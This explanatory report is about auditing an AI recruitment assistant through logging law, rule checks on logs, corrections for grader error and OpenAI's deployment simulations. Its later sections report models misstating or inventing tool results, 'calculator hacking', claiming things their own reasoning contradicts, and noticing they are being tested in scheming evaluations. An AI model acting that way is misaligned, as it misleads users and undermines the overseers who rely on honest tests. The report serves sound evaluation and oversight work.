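Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes an equivalent for robots, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a more ambitious use of the device in experimental robots that have an "ethical governor", a component that checks possible actions against ethical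 rules. The black box would store the governor's internal states in the moments before an accident so that an investigator could see exactly why the robot made the wrong decision.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The box holds one record about the robot, including its maker and the person responsible for it, one record about the box's own contents, and a long series of records about the robot's operation. These can include motor positions, sensor readings, sound, camera images, commands, replies, and a code and a reason for each decision. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recording cannot affect what the robot does.

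Winfield and colleagues call the box ethical because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one, but the box makes no ethical assessment. The draft requires an operating record to include only a header with the date and time, the robot's own clock time, and a checksum (a number that helps to detect corrupted data). The decision code and the reason for it are optional, and the manufacturer or operator decides what each code means.

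When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. At the suggested default of one record every two seconds, a box with room for 10,000 records would hold about the last five and a half hours. That is enough if a robot's owner switches it off soon after it knocks somebody over, but the relevant records would be long overwritten by the time a job applicant begins to suspect discrimination three months after her rejection.

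*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that the project behind the draft had built and tested black boxes for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The draft came out as version 0.1 with a request for comments. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the project later presented it to robotics experts and policymakers at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group. No later version seems to have appeared.

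### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the retail chain's assistant is almost certainly high-risk too.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer for logs under the deployer's control. It also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, if using the system may present a risk, to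 suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

The Act does not list the data that a recruitment log must contain. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that providers have to work this out from the system's purpose and their risk assessment. The law is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the minimum contents of those logs: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require a recruitment log to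 name the person who reviewed a rejection.

Two unfinished standards are meant to fill in the details. National standards bodies had from November 2025 to February 2026 to vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, and the StandICT catalogue still lists it as a final draft. The European standards organisation CEN sent the companion standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, out for comment on 28 May 2026. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects that foundation to the Act, so that a company following the European standard can benefit from a presumption of conformity. CEN plans to publish the European editions on 30 May and 14 June 2027, according to its listings, which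 would leave providers of recruitment software about six months to adapt.

The CEN draft goes beyond the six-month minimum for systems that could cause irreversible harm. The provider of such a system must arrange for logs to be kept until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. In its risk assessment, the provider would have to decide whether, for example, a lost job opportunity counts as irreversible.

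Neither draft guarantees that the chain could prove it kept its promise. The CEN draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement without any evidence that a recruiter had read an application, since that may be recorded only in the chain's applicant-tracking software. The ISO/IEC draft includes human oversight among the events that should trigger an entry. But according to VDE's summary, the required contents are mostly error codes, failed operations and recovery steps, and a rejection can skip review without causing a software error.

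### Checking a rule against a log

The chain's promise can be written as a rule for software to check: whenever a rejection goes out, a recruiter must already have reviewed that application. Past-time temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It describes what must have happened earlier, looking back from each point in the log. For every application *a*, the rule is:

H ( rejected(a) → O reviewed(a) )

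The arrow means "if … then". O, short for "once", means that something is true now or was true at some earlier point. H, short for "historically", means that the statement in brackets has been true at every point so far. Here is an invented log for one morning, with the result of the check for each rejection.

| Line | Time | Event | Earlier review? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Assistant gives application A a score of 41 | | |
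| 2 | 09:02 | Assistant gives application B a score of 55 | | |
| 3 | 09:03 | Assistant gives application C a score of 38 | | |
| 4 | 09:15 | Recruiter reviews A | | |
| 5 | 09:21 | Rejection goes to A | Yes, line 4 | Met |
| 6 | 09:24 | Rejection goes to B | No | Violated |
| 7 | 09:30 | Recruiter reviews B | | |
| 8 | 09:41 | Recruiter reviews C | | |
| 9 | 09:48 | Rejection goes to C | Yes, line 8 | Met |

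The monitoring software reads the lines in order and keeps a mark for each application, initially "not reviewed". Line 4 changes A's mark to "reviewed", so A's rejection passes. B's mark is still "not reviewed" at line 6, so the software reports a violation, which the review at line 7 does not undo. An end-of-day check for whether each rejected application had a review anywhere in the log would have missed this violation, because it would have found three rejections and three reviews.

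The software needs to store only one mark per application, so it never has to reread the log. It can therefore also run the check before each email goes out and hold back any rejection that would break the rule.

The rule has a loophole. Suppose A had sent a corrected CV at 09:18. The recruiter's review at 09:15 would still satisfy the rule although she never saw the correction. A stricter version uses the operator S, for "since":

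H ( rejected(a) → ( not changed(a) ) S reviewed(a) )

This requires a review at some point and no change to the application after it. A's rejection at 09:21 would now be a violation.

Some promises need a deadline before software can check them in this way. If the chain promises that every applicant will get a reply, no log can prove that it broke the promise, because the reply might still come tomorrow. Promising a reply within 30 days would make the promise checkable.

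The result can be wrong if the log is incomplete. If line 4 had been missing, the software would have raised a false alarm about A. A missing line 6 would have been worse, because without a rejection in the log the software would not have found the violation. The chain can check for missing rejections by comparing the number in the log with the number its email server sent.

Findings about the order of events also depend on accurate clocks. If the email server's clock ran ten minutes slow, B's rejection actually went out at 09:34, after the review, and there was no violation. The ISO/IEC draft requires technical documentation to justify the accuracy of timestamps, and the black-box draft has the box record both the robot's clock and its own in case they differ.

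CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator*, from the Australian national science agency's catalogue of design patterns for responsible AI, describes a component of the deployed system that could run such a check. This validator continually compares outcomes with the ethical requirements, and the organisation decides when and how often it runs. When results meet a predefined condition, the validator sends an alert that identifies the version and can trigger a rebuild of the AI component. Several of CSIRO's examples, which include Amazon and Microsoft monitoring products, track gradual changes in bias or data quality, which requires statistics over many cases.

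An automatic rebuild would be the wrong response to line 6 for the chain, because the assistant scored B properly and the fault probably lies in the settings that let the email out. CSIRO also acknowledges that a validator has difficulty with risks that are hard to quantify. Software can check whether a review preceded a rejection far more easily than it can check whether the review was fair.

### When a log can answer a question

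The rule worked because each line named the application and had a label such as "review" or "rejection". Many logs lack these details. Janssen's July 2026 technical report, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out what a log needs to support an event finding. It excludes fairness and robustness, which concern patterns over many cases.

By Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record for every case in scope. Suppose two mornings leave identical logs, but a recruiter could have stopped a rejection on only one of them. Any procedure would give the same answer for both mornings and be wrong about one, so better analysis of the logs cannot establish whether she could have stopped the rejection.

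Janssen argues that a log needs two features to avoid this. The first is typing, which assigns events to the category that matters, for example by marking a file as health data. The second is a record of the relation the answer depends on, such as which message drew on which file, or whether a permission was still valid when somebody used it. He makes the case by trying to answer four questions from a log that records only what action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it.

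| Janssen's question | Example from the retail chain | What the bare log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The assistant sends an applicant's note about a disability to an outside scheduling service | That the note was health data, and that the recipient was outside the chain |
| Was a human able to intervene? | A rejection goes out two seconds after the assistant drafts it | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
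| Did the information barrier hold? | Ethnicity data that the chain collects for bias audits must not influence the ranking | Whether anything in the ranking derived from those data |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | A manager lets the assistant send rejections until Friday but withdraws permission on Thursday | Whether the permission was still in force, and whether it covered that vacancy |

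Janssen develops the third question with a case from finance. Agent A is allowed to read files in a "deal room" that contains confidential information about a transaction. Agent B, in the same organisation, is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. One morning, A reads a file and B sends a message. Both actions were permitted, so a control that checks one action at a time finds nothing wrong. The organisation has a serious problem only if B's message drew on what A had read, and a plain list of actions doesn't show whether it did.

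The stricter of two ways to make the question precise is noninterference, which requires B's messages to be the same whatever the secret files contain. Testing this means comparing runs in which only the secrets differ, so a log of a single run is not enough unless the monitor also has information about how the system works. The more practical way is taint tracking, in which software labels the confidential data and passes the label to everything derived from them. If B's message has the label, information crossed the barrier. A single log can then answer the question because it records the type of source and the path from it to the message.

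Taint tracking also has gaps. Janssen notes that summarising text may break the trail, that a person may carry information from one screen to another, and that the method cannot trace information inside a model. The first gap is serious for language models, since much of their work is rewording text. A cautious organisation could label everything A writes after opening the deal room, but this would cause many false alarms.

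The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a log can have both features and still be incomplete, falsely labelled or deliberately misleading. Protection against tampering does not supply a missing relation, since it shows only that nobody altered the record afterwards. Janssen also predicts diminishing returns from recording more events of the same kind. If the chain logs every keystroke but never records when a manager withdraws a permission, it still cannot be used to answer the fourth question.

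One objection is that the argument is close to circular, because Janssen defines a bare log as one without the crucial information and then shows that it lacks that information. His conclusion matters in practice only if real logs are that bare and experts cannot fill the gaps from context. He acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if organisations' records already have the two features.

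He has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would receive only action logs, the second would also see how pieces of information were derived from each other, and the third would get both these relations and the legal categories. Participants could answer "cannot determine", to discourage guessing. If the panel with only logs did as well as the panel with the fullest records on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July version reports no results because recruitment had not begun, and none seem to have appeared since.

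Janssen also applies the criterion to the AI Act. A bare log might satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 without being evidence that people could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. He calls this reading defensible but contestable, and does not argue that the Act prescribes any particular format. The chain could hold a lawful log that a court cannot use to answer its question.

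### When several agents share a decision

Suppose the provider replaces the assistant with a group of agents. One reads the CV, another checks the applicant's forklift licence with an outside service, a third scores the applicant, and a coordinating agent drafts and sends any rejection. One applicant, Ms Nowak, has a valid licence, but the first agent misspells her name, so the outside service finds no match. The scoring agent then deducts points for a missing licence, and the coordinating agent rejects her.

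The logs show that every agent except the first responded reasonably to its input. No single log records the whole decision, in which Ms Nowak lost an interview because of a spelling mistake. Someone could reconstruct the decision by comparing the logs, but only if they still exist and their entries can be matched. The outside service may use its own reference numbers and delete its logs after 30 days.

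Solozobov calls these problems decision diffusion and evidence fragmentation, and adds that responsibility becomes ambiguous as agents delegate tasks to each other. He compared four types of system against six groups of fields that a decision record should contain. Systems of fixed rules filled five of the six almost automatically, systems that combine machine learning with rules partly filled some, machine learning alone did worse, and agents filled none. He based the comparison on his own analysis, using a scheme he developed for fraud detection and regulatory compliance, and did not take measurements from working systems. His result is therefore a reason to inspect agents' logs closely, but it does not prove that agents cannot produce good ones.

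A partial remedy is to give each application one case number that every agent passes on, and to record in each log entry which entry prompted it. An auditor could then trace Ms Nowak's rejection back to the misspelling. The ISO/IEC draft requires logging functions to make events traceable to each other, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A provider might argue that it cannot make an outside service keep its case numbers. The retail chain would do better to settle this in the contract, along with how long the service keeps its logs.

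### What an approval proves

Suppose a recruiter approves 120 rejections between 16:00 and 16:10, spending an average of five seconds on each application. All 120 pass the rule that a review must come before a rejection, because the log records each click as a "review", a label that overstates what a click shows.

Solozobov's scheme includes a group of fields about the independence of human judgement, but he concedes that these data alone cannot distinguish a substantive override of a machine's decision from a ceremonial one. Approvals are even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who agrees with the machine after careful thought leaves the same entry as one who never looked.

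A more detailed log makes inadequate reviews easier to detect. It could record how long the application was open, whether the screen displayed the CV or only the score, and how often the recruiter reversed the assistant's recommendation. If an application was open for only five seconds, that is strong evidence that she did not weigh it, but five minutes is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been away from her desk. If she reversed none of 900 recommendations, either the ranking was excellent or she had stopped checking it.

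Having time and authority may not be enough either. If the screen shows only a score of 41 and a summary that the assistant wrote, the recruiter has no independent information for judging the rejection. The answer to Janssen's second question, whether a human was able to intervene, would still be "yes", because the recruiter could have stopped the rejection even though she had no way of knowing that she should. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that AI agents require more than a human in the loop, and they treat auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. An approval button covers little of what these practices involve.

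The chain could test whether its reviews are effective by giving a second recruiter 200 of the rejected applications, with the CVs but without the scores or the first recruiter's decisions. If she would have interviewed 30 of those applicants, the chain has a problem that it could not have found from its log of flawless approvals.

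## Estimating how often a system misbehaves

The retail chain can test its recruiters' reviews by having a colleague reread 200 applications, but it needs to check the chat on a larger scale. The logs don't record which of the assistant's 20,000 monthly answers are misleading, so the chain has to estimate how many are.

When reviewers read 400 answers and judged 3% false, they had 12 cases. If only one answer in 400 is misleading, they would find one on average and often none. Organisations therefore use an AI grader for much of the reading, since it can label all 20,000 answers cheaply. But graders make mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, their false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases.

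### From a population to a count of flags

The chain first has to choose a population, the full set of outputs that the estimate will describe, such as "every chat answer that version 3.2 gave in March". The estimate also depends on whether the chain counts answers or applicants. The chain receives 5,000 applications a month, and its system gives 20,000 answers. Suppose each applicant asks four questions and 0.25% of the answers, spread at random, are misleading. About 1% of applicants, or 50 people, then receive at least one misleading answer. Both percentages are correct, but a company that wants to look good will prefer to publish the 0.25%.

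The chain then grades a random sample of the traffic or, if the grader is cheap enough to run, all of it. The results don't apply to any traffic the chain excluded beforehand. If the grader works only in English, for example, the chain learns nothing about the assistant's answers in Polish.

The grader labels each answer by following written instructions, which the chain should finalise before grading starts. Human reviewers also label a separate set of answers, the calibration set, without seeing the grader's labels. By comparing the two sets of labels, the chain can estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of misleading answers it flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable answers it does not flag). The comparison treats the human labels as correct, so the reviewers have to settle their disagreements first.

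Suppose the grader reads all 20,000 answers from March and flags 240, or 1.2%. In the calibration set, it flagged 80 of the 100 answers that people judged misleading (80% sensitivity) and passed 990 of the 1,000 they judged acceptable (99% specificity).

### Correcting the count

The flags are a mixture of misleading answers that the grader caught and acceptable answers that it flagged by mistake:

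flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI graders, because researchers commonly report the share of outputs a grader approves as if it were the share that deserved approval.

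The corrected rate for March is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%. The 20,000 answers divide roughly as follows.

| | Grader flags it | Grader leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 200 | 19,750 | 19,950 |
| Total | 240 | 19,760 | 20,000 |

Only 40 of the 240 flags are right, or one in six. If the chain published the raw figure of 1.2%, the assistant would look nearly five times as misleading as it is. When a behaviour is common, the raw figure is too low instead. If 30% of answers were misleading, the same grader would flag only about 25%, because the cases it missed would outnumber its false alarms.

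For rare behaviour, the corrected rate depends mostly on the grader's specificity. The next table shows the corrected rate if 1.2% of answers are flagged but the grader's true accuracy differs from the chain's estimate.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 0.25% |
| 60% | 99% | 0.34% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.21% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.88% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 0% |
| 80% | 98.5% | −0.38% |

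Sensitivity applies to the 50 misleading answers, so an error of ten percentage points changes the expected number of flagged answers by five. Specificity applies to the 19,950 acceptable ones, so an error of half a point changes that number by about 100. The chain could therefore badly misjudge how many misleading answers its grader misses and still get roughly the right rate, but even a small mistake about false alarms would make the rate badly wrong.

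A negative estimate means that no true rate could have produced this share of flags with that sensitivity and specificity, as Edwards and colleagues explain. The calibration answers may differ from the March traffic, or chance may have distorted one of the estimates. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. Such a grader flags good and bad answers equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate.

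### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Edwards and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for these errors reduces the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

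The chain has the same difficulty with its 1,000 acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for chance errors in both the calibration set and the main sample. (The interval that Rogan and Gladen originally suggested performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.) For March, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 1.0%, or from 0 to about 200 misleading answers. Labelling ten times as many acceptable answers would lower the upper end only to about 0.6% if the grader's specificity stayed the same.

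Using the grader can even be a waste of effort. If people had instead read 1,100 random answers, the same number as in the calibration set, they would have expected to find about three misleading ones. That gives an interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.8%, slightly narrower than the grader's. Lee and colleagues work out when a grader with a calibration set does better than human labels alone, which depends on both the true rate and the grader's accuracy.

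They also suggest first labelling a small pilot set, such as ten cases of each kind, and then spending the rest of the budget on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. The chain should spend nearly all of the remainder on acceptable answers. Misleading ones are also hard to find. At a rate of 0.25%, the chain would have to search about 40,000 answers, two months' worth, to collect 100. The chain could write misleading answers itself, but a grader that catches those may miss the subtler ones the assistant produces.

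### Reusing a grader on a new version

Labelling is expensive, so the chain might want to measure the grader's accuracy once and use the same figures for every later version of the assistant. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the mix of answers changes, provided the grader's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is truly acceptable and not on, say, which model wrote it.

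Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. He summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator of the correction formula. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from a standard test set, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of the biology comparisons, using the same grader accuracy figures for both models led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

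When a behaviour is rare, even a slight change in the grader's accuracy can distort the estimated rate. Suppose version 3.3 misleads applicants exactly as often as 3.2, but it writes in a chattier style and the grader's specificity falls from 99% to 98.5%. The grader now flags 1.7% of answers. If the calculation still uses a specificity of 99%, it gives a true rate of 0.88%, which makes the new version appear more than three times as misleading as the old one.

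Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference. In his simulations, a method called PPI++ performed better than the Rogan-Gladen correction. PPI++ takes the rate that people found in a labelled sample of the model's own answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the gap between the grader's rate over all the answers and its rate in that sample. PPI++ requires new human labels for each version, which removes much of the saving from using a grader, but it makes a confident mistake about version 3.3 less likely.

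### When nobody finds a case

Suppose people read 400 random answers and find none that mislead. The true rate of misleading answers could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* answers would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 400 answers, the upper 95% bound is about 3/400, or 0.75%, so up to about 150 of the month's 20,000 answers could be misleading.

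To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the chain needs to read 3,000 answers without finding a misleading one. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, it needs to read 300,000, which is more than a year of traffic. The rule also assumes that the readers catch every misleading answer. If they catch only 80%, the bound for 400 answers with none found rises from 0.75% to about 0.94%.

The chain could use the rule of three to make better use of its grader. People could read all 240 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the 19,760 that the grader did not flag. If they confirm 40 of the flags and find no misbehaviour among the 1,000, the upper bound for the unflagged answers is 3/1,000 of 19,760, or about 59. The month's total is then between 40 and about 100, or 0.2% to 0.5% of all answers. This takes 1,240 readings, slightly more than the calibration set, and gives a much narrower range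 because people have removed the false alarms.

### Conversations about mental distress

OpenAI faced these problems with far rarer cases when it estimated how often people in mental distress write to ChatGPT and how well ChatGPT replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports on an update to GPT-5, the default model.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
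|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard cases since GPT-4o, as rated by experts | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies to hard cases, as scored by graders, before and after the update | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

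The top two rows describe users, and the other three describe the model. In the suicide column, the users figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the messages figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

A rate of 0.01% is one message in 10,000. If the retail chain's grader, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, looked for such messages, only about one flag in 125 would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Without published error rates for its detectors, outsiders cannot apply the correction or calculate an interval.

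Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies, and any two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. The graders' 92% therefore measures how well replies fit OpenAI's written definition of good behaviour, and many clinicians would presumably disagree with some of the graders' labels. The experts' results also cannot be used to check the graders' results, because the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o and the graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

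The 92% figure also does not measure the share of distressed users who get a good reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Tests chosen this way are likely to produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use would.

Hard cases can also exaggerate improvement. For psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell by 89% on the test, from 73% to 8%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real traffic. Selection may explain part of the difference. A model's replies vary between attempts, so if testers pick cases where it did badly, it will probably do somewhat better on a second attempt even without an update.

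OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A request that looks harmless alone may be alarming after what the user wrote the day before, and a grader given only single replies would miss the connection. On internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, safe responses over several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These are again results on hard cases, and OpenAI does not give the starting rates.

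According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI now runs safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these settings account for the vast majority of use. A model that behaves well after reasoning at length may do worse when it replies immediately.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A hard-case test cannot show how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, and real traffic becomes available only after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI presented a way to estimate this rate earlier. They took random conversations between users and an existing model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Graders labelled the replacements, and the share they flagged became the forecast. After release,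 the team ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast's accuracy.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about web search results. For three versions, they worked retrospectively or used the traffic only as a starting point. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts and scoring rules in advance.

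The team registered a first set of these forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The team could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

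Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. Over three launches, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7, which is about what chance would give. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

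The simulation did not beat the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it did better in 8. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but a developer does not know before release which categories will change this much.

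Four of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
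| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was a success, because a forecast of no change would have missed a threefold increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the simulation would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

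To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting rates with the model's actual rates. A perfect simulation would have matched them. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this test, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error across all the forecasts of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true figure is 10.

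These rates count flagged replies and are not corrected for the graders' mistakes. Because the same graders worked before and after release, a forecast could match the later figure even if most of the flags were wrong both times. A low rate does limit the number of false alarms. A grader that flags only 4 replies in 100,000 must have a specificity of at least 99.996% on that traffic, but all 4 flags could still be mistaken.

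Rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Because a single week in March could easily be unusual, the retail chain should spread its sample over the whole month.

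### Traffic that the simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI staff, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, and everything sent through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. People who want help with something shameful or illegal may well prefer a temporary chat, so the true rates for all users could be higher. If the retail chain's provider uses OpenAI's models through the API, none of these rates describes its conversations with job applicants, and it would have to replay those conversations to estimate its own rates.

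The simulations also cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI estimates the limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so the company still needs tests designed to find the worst cases.

Agents present a different problem because they act on things outside the conversation. If the recruitment assistant looked up a forklift licence in March, a replay in April needs the register's answer from March. Letting an untested model use the live system could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had another AI model imitate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff and asked a further model to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the imitating model had no extra information,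 the simulated run was mistaken for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would produce.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public conversations, the team correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is accurate enough for a rough outside check on a provider's published rates, but the team tested the approach only against ChatGPT. Conversations in other deployments, such as job applicants' questions about shifts and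 pay, may have little in common with WildChat.

OpenAI now uses the simulation in its safety reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that unacceptable replies concerning mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies, and that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. On the difficult prompts, the new model scored slightly better than its predecessor for sexual content, so the two methods gave conflicting results. OpenAI did not adjust its significance test for the number of categories examined. At the threshold it used, about one category in ten could appear to change by chance.

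The card's median error of 1.2 times comes from replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so it measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it forecasts a new model's behaviour. It is therefore not evidence of progress from the earlier 1.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. For the same reason, it is hard to compare the 0.03% for GPT-5.5's mental-health replies, or 30 per 100,000, with the roughly 5 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. The model may have become worse, or the measurement may have changed. A forecast is useful as compliance evidence only if the company keeps using its old measuring procedure long enough to check it.

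By the autumn, OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tests that models recognise

Replayed conversations also have an advantage over artificial tests because the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users.

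Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a real conversation or a test. It classified 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or doing schoolwork.

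A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 27% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, where a model might deceive people or secretly work against them, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A broader search for any reasoning about how the model was being supervised or scored found it in 62% of the test runs and 0.12% of the real conversations. The graders judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

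A good score on an artificial test is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats real users, particularly if the test is meant to reveal dishonesty. The retail chain could reduce the problem by giving the model past applicants' questions, or by having staff pose as applicants and write the way applicants do.

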